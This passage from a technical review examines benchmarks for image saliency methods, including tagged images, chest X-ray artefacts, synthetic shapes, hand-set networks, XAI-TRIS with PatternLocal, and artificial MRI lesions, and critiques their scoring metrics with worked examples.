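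The paper's appendix gives another reason for caution. For hands, it reports a score called SISM-GT, which apparently measures the similarity between the reliant network's map and the mask, as K-SSD does. But for the blur, SISM-GT is 0.70 for the gradient and 0.92 for guided backpropagation, while K-SSD is 0.21 and 0.13. The appendix doesn't define SISM-GT or explain the difference. There is also no FAM-GT for the blur, so the false-alarm finding is based on the visible markers.

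Even a perfect map of a blurred background might not help a person much, because a highlighted background could mean that the network uses the blur, the colour of the background or some object in it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) similarly notes that most inspection of saliency maps assumes a visible shortcut, although networks can predict a patient's sex from X-rays or brain scans in which people see no sign of it.

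### When nobody suspects the marker

The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) simulates someone who looks only at untagged images and doesn't know that a tag exists. For the tag, CCM was 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag.

The lower scores don't obviously support this. On the paper's scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so the reliant network's maps did look different from the normal network's. But two normal networks trained with different random seeds might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't compare any. A user who has only one network can't make the comparison.

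Cardozo and colleagues dealt with the random seeds by training 100 reliant and 100 normal networks for each marker on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained a classifier to guess which group a map came from, using maps from 70 networks in each group, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 in each. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and highlighting the marker equally for both groups would not improve a method's score.

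With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy on one dataset of shapes was 80% for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. On another dataset it was at least 98.7% for all three. The classifier was often right even on images without the marker, where a person could see nothing wrong. So the maps do contain information about the network's reliance on the marker, although an ordinary user doesn't have 140 labelled networks to learn from.

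A saliency map can't highlight a marker that isn't in the image, so a person who inspects maps one at a time has to include an image that contains the marker. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring the pixels of the training images instead. When the training images of sheep had a red square in the corner, the method gave the square more importance as the network relied on it more.

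Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network, on the same scale of 1 to 5 as the 2020 study. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 4 for a normal network and 3 for a reliant one, whether or not participants knew about possible markers. Uninformed participants who saw only predictions gave both networks a median of 4. The maps may have made people somewhat more doubtful of the reliant network, but a 3 is far from a rejection. There is no sign in the medians that false alarms turned people against the normal network.

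### Artefacts in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They inserted an artefact into 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, with 0% as the control. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that hid the lower part of the image. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion, so accuracy alone couldn't show whether a network relied on it.

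Their main score, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the artefact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. If $T_{10}$ is that top 10% and $W$ the artefact's mask, then

$$\text{CS} = \frac{|T_{10} \cap W|}{|W|}$$

A random map scores about 0.10. No map can score 1 when the artefact covers more than 10% of the image, so scores for small and large artefacts aren't comparable. A second score is the correlation between the maps of the same image with and without the artefact. A good method's sensitivity should be near zero at 0% and rise with the proportion, while its correlation should start high and fall.

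SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to this pattern. Attri-Net is a classifier that produces a map for each disease and predicts from those maps, so it needs no separate saliency method. The other methods were LIME, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Gifsplanation, which alters the image until the prediction changes. Sun and colleagues found that the gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images contained the artefact, which agrees with its high false-alarm scores for the tag.

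The ranking of the methods depended on the artefact's shape. SHAP was excellent on the tag but performed poorly on the vertical lines, and in the example maps only Attri-Net showed the lines clearly. Sun and colleagues attribute SHAP's success to the tag's small size, which lets it fit inside one of the image regions that this version of SHAP scores as a unit. SHAP's result on the tag therefore depends partly on where the region boundaries happened to fall.

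A more basic problem with the 0% condition is that its ideal score of zero is wrong for the images Sun and colleagues selected. They scored only images for which adding or removing the artefact changed the predicted class, to make sure that the artefact had influenced the prediction. They applied this rule even at 0%, where the network never saw the artefact in training. If a tag changes the network's prediction, the network has responded to the tag, and a correct map should highlight it.

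The rule also discards too many images at 100%. The networks separated the classes almost perfectly at that level, yet for some artefacts no image passed the rule, so the scores are missing. This is possibly because removing the artefact lowered the network's output without pushing it across the threshold between the classes.

### Some false alarms may be correct

The same defence applies to the normal networks of Adebayo and colleagues. These networks had not learned that a tag means pre-puberty, but an unfamiliar tag can still affect their output. A spurious score below 0.1 doesn't rule this out. The limit applies to each class separately, so with five classes a tag could change the answer for nearly 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 40% of images in the worst case. It could also reduce the network's confidence from 99% to 60% on every image without changing any answer.

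A 2026 experiment by Clark and colleagues shows that such disturbances happen. Saliency maps of networks that had never seen a watermark highlighted it even more than maps of networks trained with watermarks. But the watermark also lowered the AUROC of the networks new to it. This measure, the probability of ranking a random dog image above a random cat image, fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats carried the watermark. Some of the attribution to the watermark may therefore have been correct.

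As with suppressors, whether a map is correct to highlight a tag depends on what the map is for. *Null importance* (2026) sorts methods by the kind of unimportance they are meant to detect. It places saliency maps under the "local functional" kind, which concerns how the network's output behaves near a given image. By that standard, a map should highlight any tag that changes the output, even if this misleads a user who is looking for shortcuts.

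To separate a method's errors from a network's real responses, experimenters can measure how much the marker changes the output that the map explains. Let $F$ be the class score before the network picks a class:

$$\Delta(x) = F(x^+) - F(x)$$

They would record $\Delta$ and the rise in mask share when the marker appears, for many images and several normal networks. If the rise shrinks towards zero with $\Delta$, the method is following the network. If the mask share rises just as much on images where $\Delta$ is close to zero, the method is probably responding to the marker's appearance. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report this comparison, because both reduce the output to a predicted class.

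Another approach is to construct a marker that has no effect. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, place two patches on an image of random noise $X$ and let an optimiser adjust their pixels. Patch $a$ raises the score $F_a$ of one class. Patch $b$ raises the score of another class, and the optimiser also minimises its effect on $F_a$, both with and without patch $a$:

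$$\left(F_a(X_{a,b}) - F_a(X_a)\right)^2 + \left(F_a(X_b) - F_a(X)\right)^2$$

The subscripts of $X$ list the patches on the image. The score is the share of attribution for $F_a$ that falls on patch $b$, all of which counts as error. This test is stricter than Yang and Kim's, which uses a dog-shaped patch, because patch $b$ is conspicuous enough to make the network detect another class.

A marker with no overall effect on the class score can still contain pixels that affect it. If half of a tag raises the score by 1 and the other half lowers it by 1, then $\Delta$ is zero, but a map that highlights both halves is correct. Mask share uses absolute values, so it would count that map as a false alarm. Experimenters can check for this cancellation by adding each part of the tag separately and measuring $\Delta$ again.

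## Boxes and coloured patches in tasks with known reasoning

Experimenters can be surer of what a network uses if they use synthetic images instead of photographs. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, put letters and boxes on a black background and labelled the images by a fixed rule, so that a network had to follow the rule to answer correctly. *AttributionLab* set the network's weights by hand instead of training it.

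### Seven rules for three objects

Kim and colleagues call their benchmark SMERF, the Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework. Its images are 64×64 pixels and contain up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10×10 pixels and a small box of 4×4. Any of these can be absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The researchers trained a separate convolutional network for each of seven rules.

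| Rule | When the answer is positive | What the map should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple) | The large box is present | Letter and small box |
| 2 (simple) | The letter is B | Both boxes |
| 3 (complex) | Both boxes are present | Letter |
| 4 (complex) | With the small box: the large box is present. Without it: the letter is B | With the small box: letter. Without it: large box |
| 5 (complex) | With the large box: the small box is present. Without it: the letter is B | With the large box: letter. Without it: small box |
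| 6 (complex) | With the small box: the letter is B. Without it: the large box is present | With the small box: large box. Without it: letter |
| 7 (complex) | With the large box: the letter is B. Without it: the small box is present | With the large box: small box. Without it: letter |

The complex rules imitate a network that combines several parts of a scene, such as one that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. Kim and colleagues left out images with combinations for which a rule gives no answer (rule 2, for example, needs a letter).

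Each network was tested on 400 or 500 new images of every remaining combination to confirm that it followed its rule. Many combinations differ by a single object, so the results show which objects change the answer. On every combination, accuracy was 100% for the simple rules and at least 90% for the complex ones. The test images were all of a kind familiar to the networks, unlike photographs with a region removed. The test can't show which pixels of an object matter, since a network might recognise a box by one corner.

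Kim and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. For intersection over union (IoU), they blurred the map and selected as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the relevant object contains. They counted an IoU above 0.5 as correct, a threshold they consider lenient. Because the selection and the object are the same size, about two thirds of the selected pixels must lie on the object to pass. For the large box, 67 of 100 selected pixels on the object give an IoU of 67/133 = 0.504.

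They also calculated the mask share separately for relevant and irrelevant objects, and again required more than 0.5 for the relevant ones. In their worked example, each pixel of a 247-pixel relevant object has an attribution of 1, and each pixel of an irrelevant object has 0.8. The selected pixels all lie on the relevant object, so its IoU is 1 and the irrelevant object's is 0. The mask shares are 0.75 and 0.24, which shows that the map highlights both objects.

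### Highlighting the wrong object

The main comparison covered ten methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference image back through the network) and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT).

Under the simple rules, most methods had an average mask share above 0.5 on the relevant object, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Every method's score fell when more objects were in the image, although the rule stayed the same. Under the complex rules, all methods did worse. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly reached 0.5 on average, Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further, and no method reached 0.5 by IoU.

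The networks for the complex rules were larger and were trained on more images, which could have affected the comparison. But Kim and colleagues found the same drop with two standard networks, VGG16 and AlexNet.

The typical failure was to highlight an object that the rule ignores. Under rule 5, most methods succeeded on images with only the small box, where the letter decides the answer, but they all failed on images with the large box, where the letter is irrelevant. A method that favoured the letter regardless of the rule would produce this pattern. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have used its maps to tell the rules apart.

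Some of these failures depend on what counts as relevant. Under rule 5, the answer for an image with the large box and the letter B is negative. Changing the letter wouldn't alter the answer, so the benchmark's correct map highlights only the box. But the letter would have made the answer positive if the box had been absent, so it receives credit under Shapley values. Suppose the output is 1 for a positive answer, 0 for a negative one, and 0.5 for an empty image, which was not in this network's training data.

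| | Change if added first | Change if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter B | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.25 |
| Large box | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.75 |

An exact calculation gives the letter a quarter of the absolute attribution. If the output for the empty image were 0, the letter would get half, and a perfect Shapley map would fail the test. So the drop under the complex rules may partly reflect a disagreement about what the mask should include. This doesn't explain the errors under the simple rules, where the irrelevant objects never affect the answer.

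### From black backgrounds to baseball stadiums

The black background favours methods that multiply by pixel values, as it did with the MNIST digits. All four methods that did badly under the simple rules lack this multiplication. Grad-CAM lacks it too and did reasonably well, so the lack of multiplication can't fully explain the bad results.

Kim and colleagues scored a random map and an edge detector alongside the saliency methods, but not the raw image. The raw image, used as a map, would have a mask share of 100% for a large box alone and 100/116 = 86% with the small box added, so it would easily pass the 0.5 threshold without a network. Its score also falls as objects are added, as the saliency methods' scores did.

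When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the networks were still 93% to 99% accurate. But in the worst combination of objects, every method's mask share was far below 0.5, even under the simple rules. Mask share dropped more than it did with a background of random noise.

They conclude that results on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit for realistic images. That is plausible, but mask share would fall even if a method treated the box exactly as before. If the background has an average brightness of 0.4, the raw image's mask share for the large box drops from 100% to

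$$\frac{100}{100 + 0.4 \times 3996} = 5.9\%$$

A fixed threshold of 0.5 is therefore quite a different test on a stadium background than on a black one. Scoring the raw image on both backgrounds would show how much of the drop is unrelated to the network.

### A network that counts colours

*AttributionLab* argues that a perfectly accurate network may not use everything the experimenters intended it to use. In its example, a network learned to classify two images correctly, one per class, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. It still classified both correctly when shown only the edge objects, but only one of the two when shown only the central objects, which suggests that it ignored them. Because the training set had only two images, the example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

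Their own hand-set network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels, and its basic part checks whether a whole number $x$ equals a chosen number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

$I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Only $x = N$ is greater than $N-1$ without being greater than $N$, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 for that number alone. Three such checks detect a colour with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$:

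$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a matching pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel of (255, 128, 0) gives 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

Suppose an image contains 6 orange pixels, 4 blue ones and a dark grey background. The probability of orange is $e^6/(e^6+e^4) = 0.88$. Repainting an orange pixel in the background colour lowers it to 0.73, and repainting a blue one raises it to 0.95. The correct map therefore gives orange pixels +1, blue pixels −1 and the background 0.

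*AttributionLab* compares maps with this answer by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$. Here $a_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is the correct value:

$$P = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|} \qquad R = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For a mask of ones and zeros, precision equals the mask share. If a map assigns 1 to each orange pixel and 0.5 to each blue pixel, its precision for the winning colour is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.86.

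The real test images contain four patches of different colours, and each pixel in a patch has an even chance of getting the patch's colour or staying background. A map that fills in the winning patch exactly therefore has a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. This limits methods that score whole regions, although LIME still did well. Its F1 depended on how it segmented the image, and was below 0.5 with one algorithm and above 0.6 with a newer one, Segment Anything.

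DeepSHAP highlighted the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Mask share does not take sign into account, so a benchmark that used only mask share would not detect this error.

In another task, the hand-set network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients with a black reference scored almost perfectly. The raw image would score perfectly too, because the correct map is 1 for white pixels and 0 for black ones. *AttributionLab* used only a random map and a constant map as model-free comparators, so this test doesn't show that the three methods' maps reflect how the network counts.

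### Insertion and deletion

Two popular scores need no mask. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. For deletion, replace the pixels of the image with a uniform value, starting with the pixels that have the highest attribution.
2. For insertion, start from a uniform or otherwise uninformative image and add the original pixels in the same order.
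3. After each step, record the network's score for the class.
4. Plot the scores against the percentage of pixels changed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A good map should have a small area under the deletion curve, because the score drops early, and a large area under the insertion curve. *AttributionLab* compared the deletion and insertion rankings with the ranking by F1 on the winning colour's pixels.

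| Method | F1 | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| IBA (limits the information that passes through a layer) | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| ExPerturb (searches for a small region that preserves the output) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 |

In *AttributionLab*, integrated gradients ranked seventh of eight methods by F1 but first by both insertion and deletion. The paper reports rank correlations with F1 of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. The ranks in its table give −0.36 and −0.19, so the agreement may be worse than reported.

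The colour of the replacement pixels can explain much of the conflict. The test replaced pixels with black, (0, 0, 0), while the background is (20, 20, 20). The two look almost the same to a person, but the designers deliberately made the network respond unpredictably to colours outside its fixed set, such as black, to imitate a trained network on unfamiliar images.

In the example with 6 orange and 4 blue pixels, suppose that each black pixel adds 3 to the blue total.

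| Change to one pixel | Orange total | Blue total | Probability of orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Orange to background colour | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Orange to black | 5 | 7 | 0.12 |
| Background to black | 6 | 7 | 0.27 |

Turning a background pixel black lowers the probability more than properly removing an orange pixel. The deletion metric would then favour a map that highlights the background, while F1 would penalise it.

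Integrated gradients with a black reference also measures what changes between black and the actual image, so it suits a deletion test that paints pixels black. Its maps scattered attribution over the background, and using the true background colour as the reference raised its F1 above 0.5. The appendix lists the true colour as the reference, but the main text gives black as the default. If black produced the seventh place, F1 and deletion were based on different comparisons, and integrated gradients made only the one that deletion tests.

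*AttributionLab* reports that insertion and deletion agree better with the F1 ranking once the network no longer reacts to unfamiliar colours, with correlations of 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. However, deletion ranked the eight methods in the same order as before, while the F1 ranking was now based on all coloured pixels instead of only the winning colour's. The higher correlation for deletion is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar colours had caused the problem. The insertion ranking did change, with DeepSHAP moving from last place to first.

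Large counts cause a separate problem. If orange leads by 100 pixels, deleting 50 orange pixels leaves the predicted probability of orange at practically 1. The deletion curve therefore stays almost flat over those 50 deletions, even though every orange pixel counts equally towards the total.

Insertion and deletion scores can also conflict on photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Integrated gradients ranked first by deletion (area 0.059) but seventh by insertion (0.500). Blurring its maps improved insertion to 0.550 but worsened deletion to 0.134. The scores therefore depend on how scattered a map is as well as on which regions it highlights.

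### Known answers and realistic networks

When a network's weights are set by hand, researchers know which pixels matter, but the network can behave unlike any network trained on photographs. The orange detector accepts only one of 16.7 million colours, whereas a trained network would normally treat two almost identical shades of orange alike.

This can distort a method's score. On the path that integrated gradients takes from the background colour to orange, the red, green and blue values change by 235, 107 and 20, a total of 362. The detector's output stays at 0 until the last 1/362 of the path and then rises to 1. If the method samples 100 evenly spaced points, at most one falls in that stretch, so the method gives the pixel either 0 or about 362/100 = 3.6 times its true effect. A colour closer to the background would have a wider stretch and a smaller error. So even here, where the correct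 answer is certain, a patch's colour can affect the score for reasons that may not matter in a trained network.

*AttributionLab* acknowledges that its network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and treats the test as a way to catch faulty methods. A method that fails the test doesn't work for all networks of that kind, but one that passes may still fail on trained networks. SMERF's networks are a little closer to ordinary ones because they learned their own weights, but they give less certainty about individual pixels.

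A later benchmark, *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), matches hand-built networks with artificial tables of numbers, each pair designed to test one kind of behaviour. In one pair, the output depends on a feature being zero, such as a heart rate of 0, which creates the same difficulty as a black marker with a black reference. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method, an error that would be hard to spot without a known answer. For images, however, *XAI-Units* places shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and uses the foreground as the mask, so experimenters again have to establish that a trained network uses the foreground.

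*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts six kinds of shape on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Training and testing use different pictures, which makes it harder for a network to succeed by memorising backgrounds. The paper describes it as reasonable to assume that the network uses the shape, but the network could use only part of it, such as a corner of a square.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions two other ways to obtain a known answer. Researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, or train a conventional network under constraints that force it to follow a chosen explanation. Constrained training could narrow the gap between SMERF and *AttributionLab*, since the weights would be learned and the reasoning would still be known in advance. For a marker benchmark, the chosen explanation would also have to specify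 which pixels of the marker the network uses.

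## Shapes and artificial lesions on different backgrounds

When Kim and colleagues put baseball stadiums behind their boxes, every method's score fell. But a stadium differs from a black background in brightness, edges and texture. Clark, Wilming and Haufe's 2023 benchmark, XAI-TRIS, uses artificial noise as its main background, so experimenters can change one property at a time. Its markers are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from Tetris. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses XAI-TRIS to test a new saliency method, PatternLocal.

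### Mixing a shape into noise

Each 64×64 image is a weighted sum of a shape and a background:

$$x = \alpha\, R(H(a)) + (1-\alpha)\, G(\eta)$$

- $a$ is the shape on an empty image.
- $H$ blurs the shape slightly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.
- $R$ moves and turns the shape in one of the tasks and does nothing in the others.
- $\eta$ is random noise, drawn independently for each pixel.
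- $G$ either leaves the noise as it is (white noise) or blurs it with a standard deviation of 10 pixels (correlated noise), which produces soft clouds.
- $\alpha$ is the signal strength, between 0 and 1. Before the addition, the designers scale shapes and noise to the same sum of squares over the dataset.

The original benchmark also uses ImageNet photographs as a third background. It has one linear task and three non-linear ones.

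| Task | How the class determines the image |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left for one class, an L near the bottom right for the other |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the noise instead of adding to it |
| XOR | Both shapes, with the same sign for one class and opposite signs for the other |
| Rigid | A T or an L at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90° |

In the XOR task, each shape is positive and negative equally often in both classes, so a network has to use both shapes together. In the linear task, the marker mask covers both places in every image, because a missing T is as informative as an L.

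Gjølbye and colleagues score the maps in two ways, and lower is better for both. The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats the absolute attributions as a pile of earth and measures how far one would have to move it to spread it evenly over the mask. They divide this by $\delta_{max}$, the largest distance between two pixels:

$$\text{EMD} = \frac{OT(|s|, W)}{\delta_{max}}$$

$OT$ is the smallest possible sum of mass times distance moved when turning the map into the mask, after scaling both to the same total mass. Importance mass error (IME) is one minus the mask share. The two scores penalise different mistakes. Suppose the mask contains two equal shapes 40 pixels apart in a 64×64 image, where $\delta_{max}$ is about 89 pixels.

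| Map | EMD | IME |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on one of the two shapes | 0.5 × 40 / 89 = 0.22 | 0 |
| Everything 3 pixels outside the two shapes | 3 / 89 = 0.03 | 1 |

IME works well when a network uses only part of a marker, because a map's score doesn't get worse if it leaves out the rest. EMD penalises near misses only slightly, which helps edge filters. A Laplace filter puts about half of its response just outside an outline, which worsens its IME score a lot but barely affects its EMD score.

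### Suppressors in a smooth background

Blurring the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar. With a blur of 10 pixels, the correlation between two background pixels at a distance of $d$ pixels is

$$\rho = e^{-d^2/400}$$

If one pixel lies inside a shape and another lies 5 pixels away, outside it, the noise correlation $\rho$ between them is 0.94. The inner pixel contains the shape plus noise, and the outer pixel contains almost the same noise without the shape. The best linear model of these two pixels has weights of 1 and −0.94, so it subtracts most of the noise and reduces its standard deviation by about two thirds. A gradient map then gives the outer pixel 0.94/1.94 = 48% of the attribution, although that pixel is a suppressor and is unrelated to the class. In white noise, $\rho$ is zero and so is the outer pixel's weight.

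Experimenters can therefore switch suppressors on and off without changing the shapes. XAI-TRIS counts attribution to the outer pixel as an error because its designers hold that only features associated with the class can be important.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe compared sixteen saliency methods with four model-free comparators: random noise, the raw image, a Laplace filter and a Sobel filter, which measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps and edge filters. This is a poor result because the networks had learned the tasks, while the filters used no labels.

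### PatternLocal on the same images

PatternLocal is designed to remove suppressors from an existing map. It extends Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern from linear models to non-linear networks.

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the image, as LIME does. Let $\tilde{y}$ be its output.
2. Weight the training images by how close they are to this image.
3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with $\tilde{y}$:

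$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate when there are few similar images.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The third feature is a suppressor, and the function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ recovers $s_1 s_2$ exactly. Its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. For $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor gets half of the total absolute attribution. PatternLocal should turn these scores into $(-1, 2, 0)$.

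The paper claims that the zero holds for any weighting that depends only on distance. This is too strong, because the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which weighting by distance changes. If $d$ has a variance of 1, like $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to $(-1, 3, 2)$ and the suppressor still gets a third of the attribution. Only a wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor's attribution completely, and a very narrow one returns the original gradient.

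The width of the neighbourhood therefore matters a lot, and Gjølbye and colleagues chose it using the true marker masks. For each dataset and signal strength, they ran up to 200 trials per method and kept the settings with the lowest EMD on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune and LIME had one, while the gradient, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and the edge filters had none. Someone looking for an unknown marker has no mask to tune against, so PatternLocal's scores are best cases.

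With that advantage, PatternLocal clearly beat all other methods in the XOR task on both backgrounds and in the rigid task on white noise. In the rigid task on correlated noise, it beat the other saliency methods, but the Sobel and Laplace filters matched or beat it.

In a separate experiment with 8×8 images, Gjølbye and colleagues isolated the effect of the suppressors. They fixed $\alpha$ at 0.2 in the XOR task and replaced white noise with correlated noise in steps. All the other methods got worse as the share of correlated noise grew, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal works as its designers intended.

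### Why the filters did well

The filters' success depends on how sharp a shape's edge is compared with the background around it. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this success to the sharp lines of the shapes, but the benchmark blurs every shape, and the filters had no such success with the same shapes on white noise. The next table gives the typical response of a Laplace filter when the shape's brightness equals one standard deviation of the noise.

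| Source of the response | Size, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| White noise | 4.5 |
| Edge of a blurred shape | 0.10 |
| Correlated noise | 0.014 |

White noise hides the shape's edge completely. In correlated noise, the edge is about seven times as strong as its surroundings, so an edge filter draws the shape's outline. Correlated noise is the easiest background for an edge filter, but it is also the one that creates suppressors and misleads saliency methods. A method that resembles an edge filter could look resistant to suppressors for this reason alone.

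This doesn't explain why the filters did worse than PatternLocal in the linear and XOR tasks, where the correlated noise is just as smooth. The difference probably comes from PatternLocal, which learns from what other training images show at the same position. That works well if the T is always near the top left and badly if it can be anywhere. Gjølbye and colleagues list this need for aligned images as a limitation. In the linear task, the filters also miss half of the mask, because only one of the mask's two places contains a shape.

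### Lesions in noise and in brain scans

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) placed artificial lesions on slices of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans and on brain-shaped cutouts of Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern common in computer graphics. Images of class 1 had no lesions, and images of class 2 had two. Each lesion was a soft-edged circle 10 pixels across with an intensity of 30%, which the researchers multiplied into the background. The lesions were in the same positions on both backgrounds.

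A small convolutional network averaged 98.3% accuracy on Perlin noise and 94.2% on MRI over three training runs. Budding and colleagues took the best network for each background and scored its saliency maps for 200 images with lesions. One score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random lesion pixel gets a higher attribution than a random background pixel. The others are mean average precision and the precision at a threshold that excludes 99% of the background.

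They found that nearly every method had a high ROC-AUC, even when the maps looked poor. This is because the lesions are small. Two circles cover about 157 of the image's 26,880 pixels, or 0.6%. If a map ranks 1,570 background pixels above every lesion pixel and the rest below, its ROC-AUC is still 0.94, but its average precision is only 0.05.

On the two stricter scores, the gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds. LRP-z, a basic form of LRP, did well on MRI but less well on Perlin noise. PatternNet, which adapts the activation pattern to deep networks, did better on Perlin noise. The maps from PatternNet, deconvolution and guided backpropagation largely reproduced the background.

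The background must have affected the methods differently. The gradient and LRP-z gave clearer maps on MRI, while guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, a relative of PatternNet, gave clearer ones on Perlin noise, and each method's pair of maps came from the same two networks. The MRI networks were less accurate on average, which could have lowered every method's score on MRI, but the networks can't be the whole reason for these differences.

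The scores also leave out a conspicuous failure. The gradient, LRP-z and PatternAttribution showed lesions in images that had none, mostly on MRI. Budding and colleagues could score only images with lesions, because the measures don't work with an empty mask, so the gradient's good result doesn't account for its false alarms in lesion-free images.

### Pre-training on photographs or on scans

Medical datasets are small, so researchers often start from a network that has already been trained on other data. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, tested whether this pre-training affects saliency maps. They used two versions of VGG-16, one pre-trained on ImageNet and the other to tell female from male brains in MRI slices. They then trained both on artificial lesions in five ways, from updating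 only the first block of layers to updating the whole network.

To make lesions, they blurred random noise, thresholded it into blobs, trimmed the blobs and sorted them by compactness. For a blob with area $A$ and perimeter $p$, this is

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

Regular lesions had to have a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. For comparison, a circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79, and a rectangle six times as long as it is wide about 0.4. The researchers added three to five lesions of one kind to each slice, and the network had to classify which kind it contained. They softened the outlines with a blur of 0.75 pixels and set the intensity parameter $w$ to 0.5, where higher values make the lesions whiter.

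Their score is the fraction of the map's n highest pixels that lie on a lesion, where n is the total number of lesion pixels. This assumes that the network uses every lesion, but one would be enough, since all lesions in a slice are of the same kind. If a network used only one of four equally large lesions, a correct map would score little more than 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues observed that the maps generally didn't highlight all the lesions. IME would be a fairer score in this case. Even within one lesion, a network that distinguishes round from elongated lesions may need only the outline, so an edge-like map could be correct.

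All networks were more than 90% accurate except those with only the first block retrained. The ImageNet versions were more accurate than the MRI versions, but every method produced worse maps for the ImageNet versions when only the first one or two blocks had been retrained. Deconvolution maps were considerably worse in other variants too, and often showed a regular grid over the brain.

More accurate networks tended to have better maps, which could hide an effect of pre-training. Oliveira and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy, and those pre-trained on MRI scored higher with every method. They suspect that the ImageNet networks retain features for cats, dogs and the like that disturb the maps when a method passes signals back through the network. Two laboratories could insert the same lesions and test the same method but get different scores because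 they downloaded different starting weights.

The scores also varied widely from image to image, even among the 2,371 test images that all networks classified correctly. So a method's average score does not reliably indicate whether its map of a particular scan is right.

### PatternLocal on artificial lesions

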